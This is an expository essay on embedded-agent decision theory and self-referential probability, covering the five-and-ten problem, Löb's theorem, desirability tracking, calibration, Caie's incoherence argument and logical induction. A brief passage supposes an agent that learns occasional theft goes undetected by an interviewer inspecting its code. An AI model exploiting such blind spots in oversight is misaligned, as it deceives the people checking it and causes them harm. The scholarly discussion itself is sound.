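If the agent is certain that it won't do A, the formula for A's desirability gives $0/0$, so A's desirability is undefined. The agent therefore can't conclude that A is worse than what it plans to do.

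An agent that knows itself well can easily become certain of its choice before making it. In 1979 the philosopher Frederic Schick argued that an agent that knows its options, its preferences and its own rule for choosing can work out what it will choose, and then has no choice left to make. Demski and Garrabrant similarly argue that a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code and inputs is certain of its act before it has compared any options.

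Joyce and Hájek reply that being certain you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it. That is true in ordinary speech, but it doesn't tell us what the act is worth. Joyce can assign the act a value by adding causal facts about what it would bring about. Herrmann objects that this adds powers the agent is certain it will never use, which violates the austerity condition, as Savage's theory did.

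An agent that always keeps a little doubt about what it will do can calculate the desirability of each option, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this doesn't make the result sensible. In a case like one they describe, a robot can go left to a reward of 5 or right to a reward of 10. It almost always goes left, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably drive off a cliff, for a reward of −100. The desirability of going right is therefore about −100, so the robot goes left, and its belief that it only goes right when damaged remains true.

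A better method is to make the agent try every option occasionally, for example by having it switch to a different act whenever it is too sure what it will do. The robot would then sometimes go right while working properly and find the 10. But an act can have different results as a rare experiment than as a regular choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft, so the agent would learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable. If it then decided to steal regularly, it wouldn't get the job.

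### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong without any probabilities. In the five-and-ten problem, a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and all it cares about is how much money it gets. The program knows its own code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whichever note it takes. For a fixed length of time, it searches for proofs of statements of this form:

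> If I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$.

The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although one would expect it to find none.

The explanation uses a theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove $P$ itself. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument goes as follows:

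1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$. With enough time, the program will find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program will take the 5.
2. It will then get 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It will not take the 10. In the logic it uses, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
4. So if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true. The program's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
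5. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of $P$.
6. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

The program has not made a logical error. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true in its logic, but only because it doesn't take the 10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the extra time lets it find the proof. Being unsure of the situation doesn't help much either, because a program that is 95% confident it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

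The rule is somewhat contrived, because the program takes the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that stops at the first proof that gives a value for each note, then takes the note with the higher value. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly proves that the notes are worth 5 and 10, and takes the 10. But if we rewrite the environment so that it behaves the same way and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may bypass the analysis and again use Löb's theorem.

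People have no difficulty with this choice. You know you will take the $10, but you can still say that you would get $5 if you took the $5, and then take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we don't know how to formalize what people are doing here, not to predict that future machines will take the $5.

Savage's theory avoids the problem because its tables give outcomes even for acts the agent will never perform. This is the natural way to describe a program's decision from outside, where we can replace the program with another. The program itself can't observe what another program would have received in its place, and if it knows its own code, it can prove that it will never perform the act in one of the table's two rows.

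### Recognizing what you control

Herrmann tries to find the options of Jeffrey's agent in the agent's own credences and desirabilities, instead of supplying a list from outside. He proposes that if you control something, learning that one possibility would be better makes you more confident that it will happen. He calls this desirability tracking. For example, learning that rain would ruin a picnic makes you less confident that you will go on the picnic, but no less confident that it will rain.

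In his example, the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. He would win against Apollo alone but lose if Apollo's sister Artemis joined in. He plans to ask a prophet whether she will, but the prophet may not answer. Suppose his credence that Artemis will join in is 0.4, and he thinks the prophet has a 1/2 chance of answering whether or not she will. If he hears nothing, he will fight. He will stay at home only if Artemis will join in and he finds out, which has probability 0.2, so his credence that he will fight is 0.8. He has this credence while he deliberates, and it reflects only his uncertainty about what he will learn.

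For complete control, Herrmann considers a set of possible acts $A_1, A_2, \dots$, of which exactly one will happen. For each act $A_n$, there must be some evidence $E_n$ that the agent might learn, such that

$$U(A_n \text{ and } E_n) > U(A_m \text{ and } E_n) \text{ for every other } A_m, \qquad P(A_n \mid \text{the agent learns } E_n) = 1.$$

$E_n$ can be empty, which covers what the agent does if it learns nothing. There must also be no evidence that would make an act best without making that act certain.

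Partial control requires only that $A_n$ is more likely given that the agent learns $E_n$ than given $E_n$ alone, and that no other act is. For example, a storm makes a sailor more likely to stay ashore even if he hasn't heard about it, because the harbour may close. If he has partial control, learning of the storm makes him even more likely to stay ashore. Herrmann thinks Vavova's marathon runner has partial control.

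This gives the Jeffrey–Bolker theory a way to identify options without an outside list, and explains how an agent can have credences about its own acts while it is still deciding. It also preserves part of Levi's argument, because Hyperion is certain what he will do once he has learned everything he is going to learn. Herrmann accepts that the agent therefore never chooses among several acts it still considers possible. He thinks deliberation is enough, and that an agent that sees itself as part of nature cannot have a stronger kind of free choice.

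Herrmann leaves open whether desirability tracking is sufficient for control, but the following case suggests it isn't. Suppose you are a passenger, and you and the driver hear the same traffic reports and want the same things. If you learn that the motorway is blocked, the back road becomes the better route, and you become certain that the driver will take it. Your credences meet the condition for complete control, but you don't control which road the driver takes. Herrmann suggests that one could replace the conditional probabilities with causal ones. This would give the right answer in the passenger's case, because your hearing the report doesn't cause the driver to turn off. But the agent would then need beliefs about causes, which Jeffrey had tried to do without.

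Herrmann also assumes that the agent has a single probability function, which Bolker's axioms don't guarantee. This doesn't matter for complete control, because all the probability functions that fit an agent's preferences assign certainty to the same propositions. It can matter for partial control, because reweighting by desirability can change which of two probabilities is larger.

Desirability tracking also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. If an agent is certain from the start that it will take the $5, nothing it could learn would make it take the $10, so by Herrmann's condition it doesn't see itself as having a choice. That is a fair description of the agent, but the agent still takes the $5 when it could take the $10.

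### Problems that an agent with accurate beliefs can't face

Decision theorists often test their theories on the Smoking Lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people want to smoke and causes cancer. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke, because smoking can't give her the lesion. An evidential decision theorist seems to have a reason not to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

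Demski argues that nobody can pose this problem to a causal decision theorist who has accurate beliefs about herself. If everyone in the population reasoned as she does and enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke, and only half of smokers would have the lesion. If she is unusual, the 90% figure may be true of other people but not of her, because she would smoke with or without the lesion. Either way, if she knows how she decides, she can't believe that her smoking is evidence of the lesion.

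Demski therefore defines a decision problem as something that takes an agent's method of choosing as input. The method receives a description of a situation and picks an act, and the problem determines what happens as a result. The problem is calibrated for that method if the beliefs in the description match the results. Demski thinks it unfair to criticize a method for failing a problem that gives the agent false beliefs about itself, so the Smoking Lesion is no objection to causal decision theory. But if an evidential agent never smokes, its accurate credence that it will smoke is zero. The desirability of smoking is then undefined, and evidential decision theory needs an extra rule for this case.

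It isn't obvious which beliefs have to be accurate. A predictor may need to work out what an agent would do if it saw an empty box, even though the box will turn out to be full. Demski's preferred definition allows this, and it favours agents that choose a whole policy in advance. A stricter definition favours agents that act on what they currently know. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even inside the predictor's simulation, so an agent that seems to see an empty box has to allow that the box may not be real.

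David Lewis took the opposite view of accuracy in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He was answering a defence of evidential decision theory which says that the lesion must work through an urge the smoker can feel. Once she notices the urge, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Lewis replied that this defence works only for people who know their own minds, and that decision theory should also tell less self-aware people what to do.

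Lewis is surely right if the purpose of a decision theory is to give advice, because people who need advice often misjudge themselves. Demski is thinking about designing an agent, and a designer has no reason to deliberately give it false beliefs about itself. But an embedded agent will have some false beliefs about itself anyway, because it can't hold a complete model of itself. Demski concedes that calibration is often an unrealistic assumption, and would eventually like to replace it with guarantees about what an agent learns from experience. For example, a causal decision theorist who keeps smoking should eventually notice that she always smokes.

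Experience is less helpful for correcting beliefs about acts the agent never performs. In the five-and-ten problem, the program that takes the $5 expects to take it and to get $5, and it is right about both. Its beliefs are calibrated, since they match everything that happens, but it still passes up the $10.

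## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

An embedded agent's credences are facts about its world, just as its choices are, so it can have credences about them too. Some of these can't be accurate. Take this sentence, $S$:

> My credence in this sentence is not greater than 1/2.

If your credence in $S$ is 1/2 or less, $S$ is true, and your credence is too low by at least 1/2. If your credence is greater than 1/2, $S$ is false, and your credence is too high by more than 1/2. $S$ resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", but it isn't contradictory, because $S$ is either true or false whatever your credence is. Someone else who knows your credence can know which.

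*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and promotes only people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide what she thinks, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position wouldn't believe this about her boss, because she couldn't believe it while knowing her own credences and obeying the probability laws. But Alice may have excellent evidence about her boss. Campbell-Moore also points out that the same response doesn't work for $S$, because the link between $S$ and your credence is a matter of logic.

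Sentences like $S$ are also hard to ban. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, explains that they appear in languages that contain arithmetic and can express generalizations about an agent's beliefs, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something". They can even arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, says he has little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. If Smith wins the election, his remark was partly about itself.

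### Caie's argument for breaking the probability laws

A tightrope walker who succeeds only if she is confident can have credences that are both coherent and perfectly accurate, but nobody can have a perfectly accurate credence in $S$. The best you can do is keep your error small, and the philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that this can require breaking the laws of probability.

The table shows the total squared error for three pairs of credences.

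| Credence in $S$ | Credence in not-$S$ | Is $S$ true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Yes | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | No | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

Coherent credences in $S$ and its negation have the form $x$ and $1-x$. Their error is $2(1-x)^2$ if $x$ is at most 1/2 and $2x^2$ otherwise, so the best coherent pair is 1/2 and 1/2, with an error of 0.5. The incoherent pair, 1/2 and 0, has half that error. No pair does better, because your credence in $S$ is always wrong by at least 1/2.

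Credences of 3/4 and 1/4 still dominate 1/2 and 0. But as with the tightrope walker, switching to the dominating pair would change the facts. It would turn $S$ from true to false and raise your error from 0.25 to 1.125.

Alice's best credences are 1/2 that she will get the promotion and 1 that she won't, because at exactly 1/2 she doesn't get it. So on Caie's view her two credences should add up to 3/2, but they should add up to 1/2 if her boss would promote her at exactly 1/2. It is hard to believe that such a small detail should change what her credences ought to add up to.

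Dutch book arguments have the same problem. Suppose an agent uses its credence in $S$ as its price for a $1 bet on $S$. If the price is $0.50 or less, $S$ is true, so an opponent can buy the bet and collect $1. If the price is higher, $S$ is false, so the opponent can sell the bet and pay nothing. The agent loses at least $0.50 at any price. The opponent doesn't have to influence the outcome, as the courier did by delivering the parcel early or late, because the agent's credence already determines whether $S$ is true. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent can't avoid a Dutch book whatever its credences are, even if they are coherent.

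Choosing the credences that lead to the smallest sure loss would again favour incoherence. With one bet on $S$ and one on its negation, an agent with credence 1/2 in $S$ and 0 in its negation loses $0.50 on the first bet and nothing on the second, while an agent with credence 1/2 in each loses $0.50 on each bet.

Caie raised a similar objection to Bas van Fraassen's argument that rational credences must be able to match frequencies. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains van Fraassen's idea with a pack of cards. If your credence that each card is a diamond is 1/4, it matches the frequency of diamonds in the pack. But suppose you have the same credence in each of many sentences like $S$. The sentences are all true if that credence is 1/2 or less, and all false otherwise, so the credence can't match the frequency of truths among them.

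Mahtani suggests asking only whether the credences could match the frequencies if someone else held them. Billy can have accurate credences about a sentence about Annie's beliefs, even if Annie can't. Caie replies that it is hard to see why we should care about this unless matching the frequencies is a goal. If it is a goal, it doesn't help Annie that her credences would be accurate if Billy held them.

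### Should the effects of a belief count?

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr rejects Caie's conclusion because, when confidence helps you succeed, the same reasoning can require a certainty that your evidence doesn't seem to support. Suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. If you are certain you will succeed, you will, and if you are certain you will fail, you will fail. Your credence is perfectly accurate in both cases, whereas a credence of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25 whether you succeed or fail. So if you choose your credence for accuracy, you must be certain of one outcome, and it doesn't matter which. But the teacher gave you no more reason to expect success than failure. It would be strange if this evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of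 failure, but nothing in between.

Carr therefore thinks we should assess credences without counting their effects on what they are about. The usual calculations of expected accuracy already work this way. If you start with a credence of 1/2 in success, they give certainty of success an expected error of $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and a credence of 1/2 an expected error of only 0.25. This removes Caie's reason to be incoherent, but Carr accepts that the calculated error may differ from the error you would expect to have. Here, you know that if you became certain of success, your error would be 0, not 0.5. Defenders of the accuracy argument usually say we should obey the probability laws to get closer to the truth. On Carr's view they can't say this, and need another reason to care about the quantity they are calculating.

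James Joyce, who developed the modern accuracy argument, suggested as a compromise that it might be wise to adopt incoherent credences about $S$ and yet irrational to have them, just as it can be wise to take a pill that will make you choose irrationally later. Carr replies that this doesn't help with the handstand example, because once you are certain that you will succeed, nothing is wrong with your credences, and one can only object to how you came to have them.

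Campbell-Moore also rejects Caie's rule. For other self-referential sentences, the rule can require an agent to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences, to be wrong or unsure about its own credences, or even to have negative credences if we allow those. The rule also depends on how we measure error. If we count only the larger of the two errors, credences of 1/2 and 1/2 are as good as credences of 1/2 and 0.

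Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent shouldn't bet according to its credences in this case, so that it avoids the Dutch book. If you know that your credence in $S$ is 1/2, you know that $S$ is true, so a $1 bet on $S$ is worth $1 to you and you can refuse to sell it for $0.50. You avoid the loss, but it becomes unclear what it means for your credence to be 1/2. If credences are dispositions to act, as Ramsey thought, and you act in every way as if $S$ were certain, then your credence seems to be 1 after all, which would make $S$ false.

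Perhaps your credence in $S$ shouldn't be a single number. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that you should suspend judgment about $S$, and represents this with an imprecise credence, which is a set of numbers. Campbell-Moore's formal theory similarly gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. If your credence in $S$ ranges from 0 to 1, it is neither definitely above 1/2 nor definitely at or below it, so you can't work out from it whether $S$ is true.

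The problem can come back with a different sentence, such as "I suspend judgment about this sentence, or my credence in it is at most 1/2". If you suspend judgment about it, it is true, and you can see that it is. Philosophers call this a revenge problem. Bowen responds that it can be indeterminate which attitude a rational agent has. This may be right, but an indeterminate attitude is even further from the precise credences that the representation theorems are supposed to provide.

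### Knowing your credences to within any margin

Much of the trouble comes from assuming that you know exactly what your credences are. The sentence $S$ is true exactly when your credence in $S$ is 1/2 or less. If you are coherent and know that your credence is in that range, you should be certain that $S$ is true, and if you know that it is greater than 1/2, you should be certain that $S$ is false. In both cases, the credence you should have contradicts the one you know you have.

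Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that an agent can have coherent credences if its knowledge of those credences is slightly inexact. Their 2013 paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", concerns formal languages that can describe the probabilities of their own sentences. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the 2013 result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because such a language can still contain its own probability function.

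Write $P(\varphi)$ for the agent's credence in a sentence $\varphi$, and $P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ for the expression that refers to this credence within the language. Exact self-knowledge would mean that for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \iff P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this is impossible. Let $G$ be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in $G$ is less than 1". If the agent's credence in $G$ were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore certain of $G$, so its credence would be 1, which is a contradiction. If its credence in $G$ is 1, the agent is certain that this credence is less than 1. By the right-to-left half of the condition, the credence is then in fact less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

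Christiano and his co-authors keep only the left-to-right half, which is their reflection principle:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

An agent that satisfies this principle knows each of its credences to within any margin, however small, but may not know them exactly. For example, its credence in $S$ must be exactly 1/2. If it were less than 1/2, the agent would be certain of this, and so certain that $S$ is true, which would make its credence 1. If it were greater than 1/2, the agent would be certain that $S$ is false, which would make its credence 0. The agent is certain that its credence in $S$ is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But it has a credence of only 1/2 that its credence in $S$ is at most 1/2, because that is what $S$ means.

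To prove that such credences exist, we can start with any coherent probability function and list every statement of the form "the probability of $\varphi$ is between $a$ and $b$" that is true of it. We then take all the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on this list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one function assigns probability 1 to every statement on its own list. This proof doesn't show how to compute the function, but logical induction later achieved a similar kind of approximate self-knowledge with a computable method.

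The missing exactness leads the agent to believe that its credence in $G$ falls short of 1 by an infinitely small amount. This credence has to be 1, so the agent is certain that the credence is less than 1. But by the reflection principle, it is also certain that the credence is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99, and so on. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every agent of this kind gives probability zero to the ordinary number system, which has no infinitely small amounts. The proof assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive possibilities. The post also constructs a version that keeps to ordinary numbers by assuming only finite additivity, as de Finetti did.

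The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that, though its credences are coherent, the agent can't assign even a small positive probability to being coherent and satisfying a version of the principle.

These drawbacks seem less serious than incoherence. A coherent agent that can express sentences like $S$ has to be slightly unsure about some of its own credences, even if it has unlimited time and memory.

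### When being unsure of your credences costs money

Real agents are often far from certain about their own beliefs, or wrong about them. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) discusses people who sincerely deny having any racial bias but choose between equally good CVs according to the racial associations of the applicants' names. If credences are dispositions to act, these choices may be better evidence of people's beliefs than their statements are.

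Roush argues that being wrong about your own credences needn't expose you to a sure loss, contrary to what many people have thought. On this view, such a mistake shows a lack of knowledge, like forgetting that you own a book, rather than irrationality. The usual rule for connecting your credences with your beliefs about them, Self-Respect, is that your credence in something, conditional on your having credence $x$ in it, should be $x$. Roush argues that this rule protects people from a sure loss only if they know their own credences, and proposes a more general rule that also protects people who don't.

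Similar questions arise about future credences. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which differs from the one for formal languages, requires your credence today to equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each is:

$$C(E) = \sum_x x \cdot C\big(C^+(E) = x\big).$$

Here $C$ is your credence today and $C^+$ is your credence tomorrow. For example, if an experiment is equally likely to raise your credence in a theory to 0.6 or lower it to 0.2, your credence today should be 0.4.

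*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) examines whether an agent that violates Reflection is open to a Dutch book. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin tonight. If it lands heads, the agent will be certain of heads tomorrow. If it lands tails, she will still have a credence of 1/2 in heads. The expected value of tomorrow's credence in heads is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, but her credence today is 0.5, so she violates Reflection.

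Oddly, after tails she doesn't infer from her own uncertainty that the coin landed tails. One explanation is that she is unstable. She knows she is uncertain, but now takes seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and she failed to become certain of it. Another explanation is that she is non-introspective, meaning she doesn't know she is uncertain. She has a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads and that she is certain of it.

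A bookie who can see her prices can exploit her. Today the bookie pays her $0.50 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Tomorrow, if her price for the same bet is still $0.50, the bookie sells her two of them. If the coin lands heads, she pays out $1. If it lands tails, she has spent $1 on two worthless bets. After counting the $0.50 she received today, she loses $0.50 either way.

If she is unstable, she has no defence. If she is non-introspective, she can notice the price she is about to name, realize that she would name it only after tails, and change it. She then avoids the loss, but she also stops violating Reflection. Hiding her prices doesn't change much, because the bookie can offer her a small bet and see whether she takes it, and she can learn the same thing from her own response.

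The result is different if the bookie has to fix every bet in advance. Zollman and Dorst show that an unstable agent still loses, using these two bets:

| | Heads, and she is certain of it | Heads, and she is uncertain | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | $2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | $7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she gives the middle column a credence of zero, so the first bet has an expected value of $0.50 and she accepts it. If the coin lands tails, tomorrow she will give each of the last two columns a credence of one half. The second bet will then have an expected value of $2, so she will accept that too. She loses $1 however the coin lands.

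A non-introspective agent is safe from every set of bets fixed in advance, because she can expect her credences tomorrow to guide her at least as well as those she has today. If the coin lands heads, she will know it, and if it lands tails, she will be no worse informed than before. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin even when it lands heads, but this would make her less informed. So if she can't infer tails from her own uncertainty, violating Reflection seems better than obeying it.

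Whether she can make this inference depends on how reliably she acts on her credences. If she always does, and knows that she does, then every choice that depends on a credence is a perfect test of that credence. But Zollman and Dorst point out that people's actions are noisy. She might accept an even bet when her credence is 0.4, because some random disturbance pushed her into it. She can then stay unsure of her credences, and keep violating Reflection, however often she acts.

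Noise also makes it harder to say what a Dutch book is. An agent with credences of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would normally buy a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.50 and lose $0.50. If noise might make her refuse one of the bets, her loss is likely but not certain. Zollman and Dorst consider judging such agents by what they would do without the noise, but leave open what the agent and the bookie should then know about her credences. Embedded agents made of imperfect parts will have this problem to some degree, so we need to revise the idea of a sure loss before applying it to them.

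### What the other derivations assume

De Finetti's theorem and the accuracy argument both assume that the facts stay fixed while the agent's credences vary, and $S$ violates this assumption. The other derivations have different problems with $S$.

Cox's theorem concerns how plausible a statement is given some information. If the agent's information includes its exact grade for $S$, that information settles whether $S$ is true. The agent should then be certain that $S$ is true or certain that it is false, but either way the grade it should have differs from the one it knows it has. So Cox's assumption that every statement has a single grade given any information fails if the agent can know its own grades exactly.

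Savage required that the states of the world not depend on which act the agent chooses. This requirement doesn't rule out $S$, which in Savage's terms means something like "I don't prefer a bet on this sentence to the same bet on a fair coin". The truth of $S$ depends on the agent's preferences, not on which bet it takes. If the agent knows those preferences, it knows whether $S$ is true, and it should then change those preferences. The theorem therefore also requires that the agent's preferences not reveal which state is actual.

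Jeffrey's theory allows propositions about the agent's own credences, but an agent certain of its exact credence in $S$ would again have to treat $S$ as certain or impossible. The meaning of $S$ is also unclear if credences are only whatever numbers fit an agent's preferences. Ana's preferences about her university application fitted both a credence of 1/2 that she would get a place and a credence of 3/4, so the statement that her credence is at most 1/2 would be true on one description of her preferences and false on the other.

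## Agents that cannot work out every consequence

An agent can be unsure of something simply because it hasn't had time to work it out. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice like this: you can have $0.60 for certain, or a bet that pays $1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Nobody has a practical way to compute that digit. About half of π's known binary digits are 1s, and they show no obvious pattern, so it seems sensible to take the $0.60. But the usual theory implies only that you should compute the digit and then choose whichever option pays more.

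Savage raised this problem for his own theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Someone who followed the theory would have to compute the digit of π even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in a paper the same year that the problem is entirely general.

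### Why the bet must cost $0 or $1

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why an agent that obeys the probability laws cannot be uncertain about a digit of π. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is 1. That is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain that the digit is 1. If the digit is 0, the agent must be certain of that instead. A bet that pays $1 if the digit is 1 is therefore worth either $1 or $0 to a coherent agent.

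Each of the four derivations assumes somewhere that the agent can work out every consequence of its beliefs. Cox required equivalent statements to have the same degree of plausibility, and all truths of arithmetic are equivalent given its axioms. Under de Finetti's theorem, even a single bet at $0.50 on a mathematical statement is a Dutch book if the possible cases have to obey mathematics.

In Savage's theory, the bet on the digit has the same payoff in every state, so it is the same act as either a gift of $1 or a gift of nothing, and the agent can't prefer that gift to the bet. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory also treats equivalent propositions as a single object, so "The digit is 1" is either the proposition that is certain to be true or the contradiction, which the agent doesn't rank.

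One could instead treat "the digit is 1" as an unanalysed statement, like "it will rain". Hacking and others have proposed relaxing the probability laws in roughly this way, so that an implication restricts the agent's credences only once the agent has proved it. But as Garrabrant and colleagues object, this doesn't settle what the credences should be before the proof. An agent could be 99% confident, for no reason, that the digit is 1 until it finished computing the digit.

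### An offer no omniscient agent can face

More computing power would help with π, but it can't make an embedded agent omniscient. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option pays $0.50. The risky option pays $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the program is deterministic, knows every logical truth, and takes whichever option it believes is worth more. Its choice follows logically from its code, so it knows what it will choose. If it knows it will take the safe option, it knows the risky one is worth $1, so it takes the risky one. If it knows it will take the risky option, it knows that option is worth nothing, so it takes the safe one. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program can exist. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the program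 reaches a consistent but bad conclusion.

The safe option is the sensible choice, since anyone who takes the risky one gets nothing. Jeffrey's theory recommends it to an agent that is unsure what it will do. But an omniscient agent that was going to take the safe option would assign zero credence to taking the risky one, so the risky option's desirability would be undefined.

Oesterheld and colleagues admit their example is extreme, but ordinary games are similar. In rock-paper-scissors, each player wants to do what the other doesn't expect. Two deterministic programs with copies of each other's code can't both predict the other's move and choose the move that beats it.

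### A daily market in sentences

Logical induction weakens de Finetti's standard by considering only opponents with limited computing power and only losses that continue without end. It works as follows:

1. Every day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A separate process keeps a growing list of proved sentences. On day $n$, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.
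3. Traders look at the prices so far and buy or sell shares. Each trader is a computer program, and its running time on day $n$ can grow only as fast as some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.
4. We work out what each trader's cash and shares would be worth under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the list hasn't yet ruled out.

Write $T_i$ for a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, and $D_n$ for the list on day $n$. The trader's possible net worths are

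$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\},$$

where $W$ is an assignment of true and false. The trader exploits the agent if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it can win any amount while risking only a fixed amount. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5. Each share is worth $1 from then on, so the trader exploits the agent by gaining $0.50 a day forever.

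A trader can also profit from sentences that have no proof. Suppose "$A$ or $B$" is provable, but neither $A$ nor $B$ is. If $A$ costs $0.20 and $B$ costs $0.30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "$A$ or $B$" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment consistent with the list.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can set prices that satisfy the criterion. Their proof requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, and the agent would lose money at any price on the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below $0.50", as it would on the self-referential sentence $S$. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Each day, the program combines more of the traders into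 one large trader and looks for prices at which this large trader can't profit.

### What the agent learns

The prices of a logical inductor must converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying a sentence when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The prices they converge to also obey the laws of probability. If they didn't, a trader could make the same trades as de Finetti's opponent every day and make unlimited profits.

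Before its prices settle, the agent often anticipates what the proofs will show. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Running it on a particular input proves this for that input, but nobody can prove it for all inputs at once. On day $n$, the agent prices the sentence saying that the output for input $n$ will be 0, 1 or 2. This price approaches $1 as $n$ grows, even if the program would take thousands of years to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

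Suppose that each day the agent prices a new bet that some binary digit of π is 1, and the digit is so remote that none of the agent's calculations by then help to predict it. The prices of these bets approach $0.50, because if they stayed at $0.60, a trader could sell the agent shares and gain $0.10 per share on average. For bets that a decimal digit is 7, the price approaches $0.10. Both results depend on the digits being unpredictable with the available computing power. Once the agent computes a digit, its price for that bet goes to $0 or $1.

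The agent is also well calibrated, but in a weaker sense than usual. Among sentences that it prices at about $0.80, the proportion of true ones approaches 80% if it converges at all. It may not converge if the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on one remote digit for that group. A price of $0.50 is sensible for each new group, but the latest group always contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so the proportion of true ones keeps swinging between high and low values.

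*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also discusses the agent's beliefs about itself. A logical inductor learns its own current prices to within a margin that shrinks to zero. Suppose a friend with a brain scanner asks how likely it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. As with $S$, any confident answer would be wrong. A logical inductor's credence in such claims gets so close to 80% that the inductor can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

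### No guarantee for today

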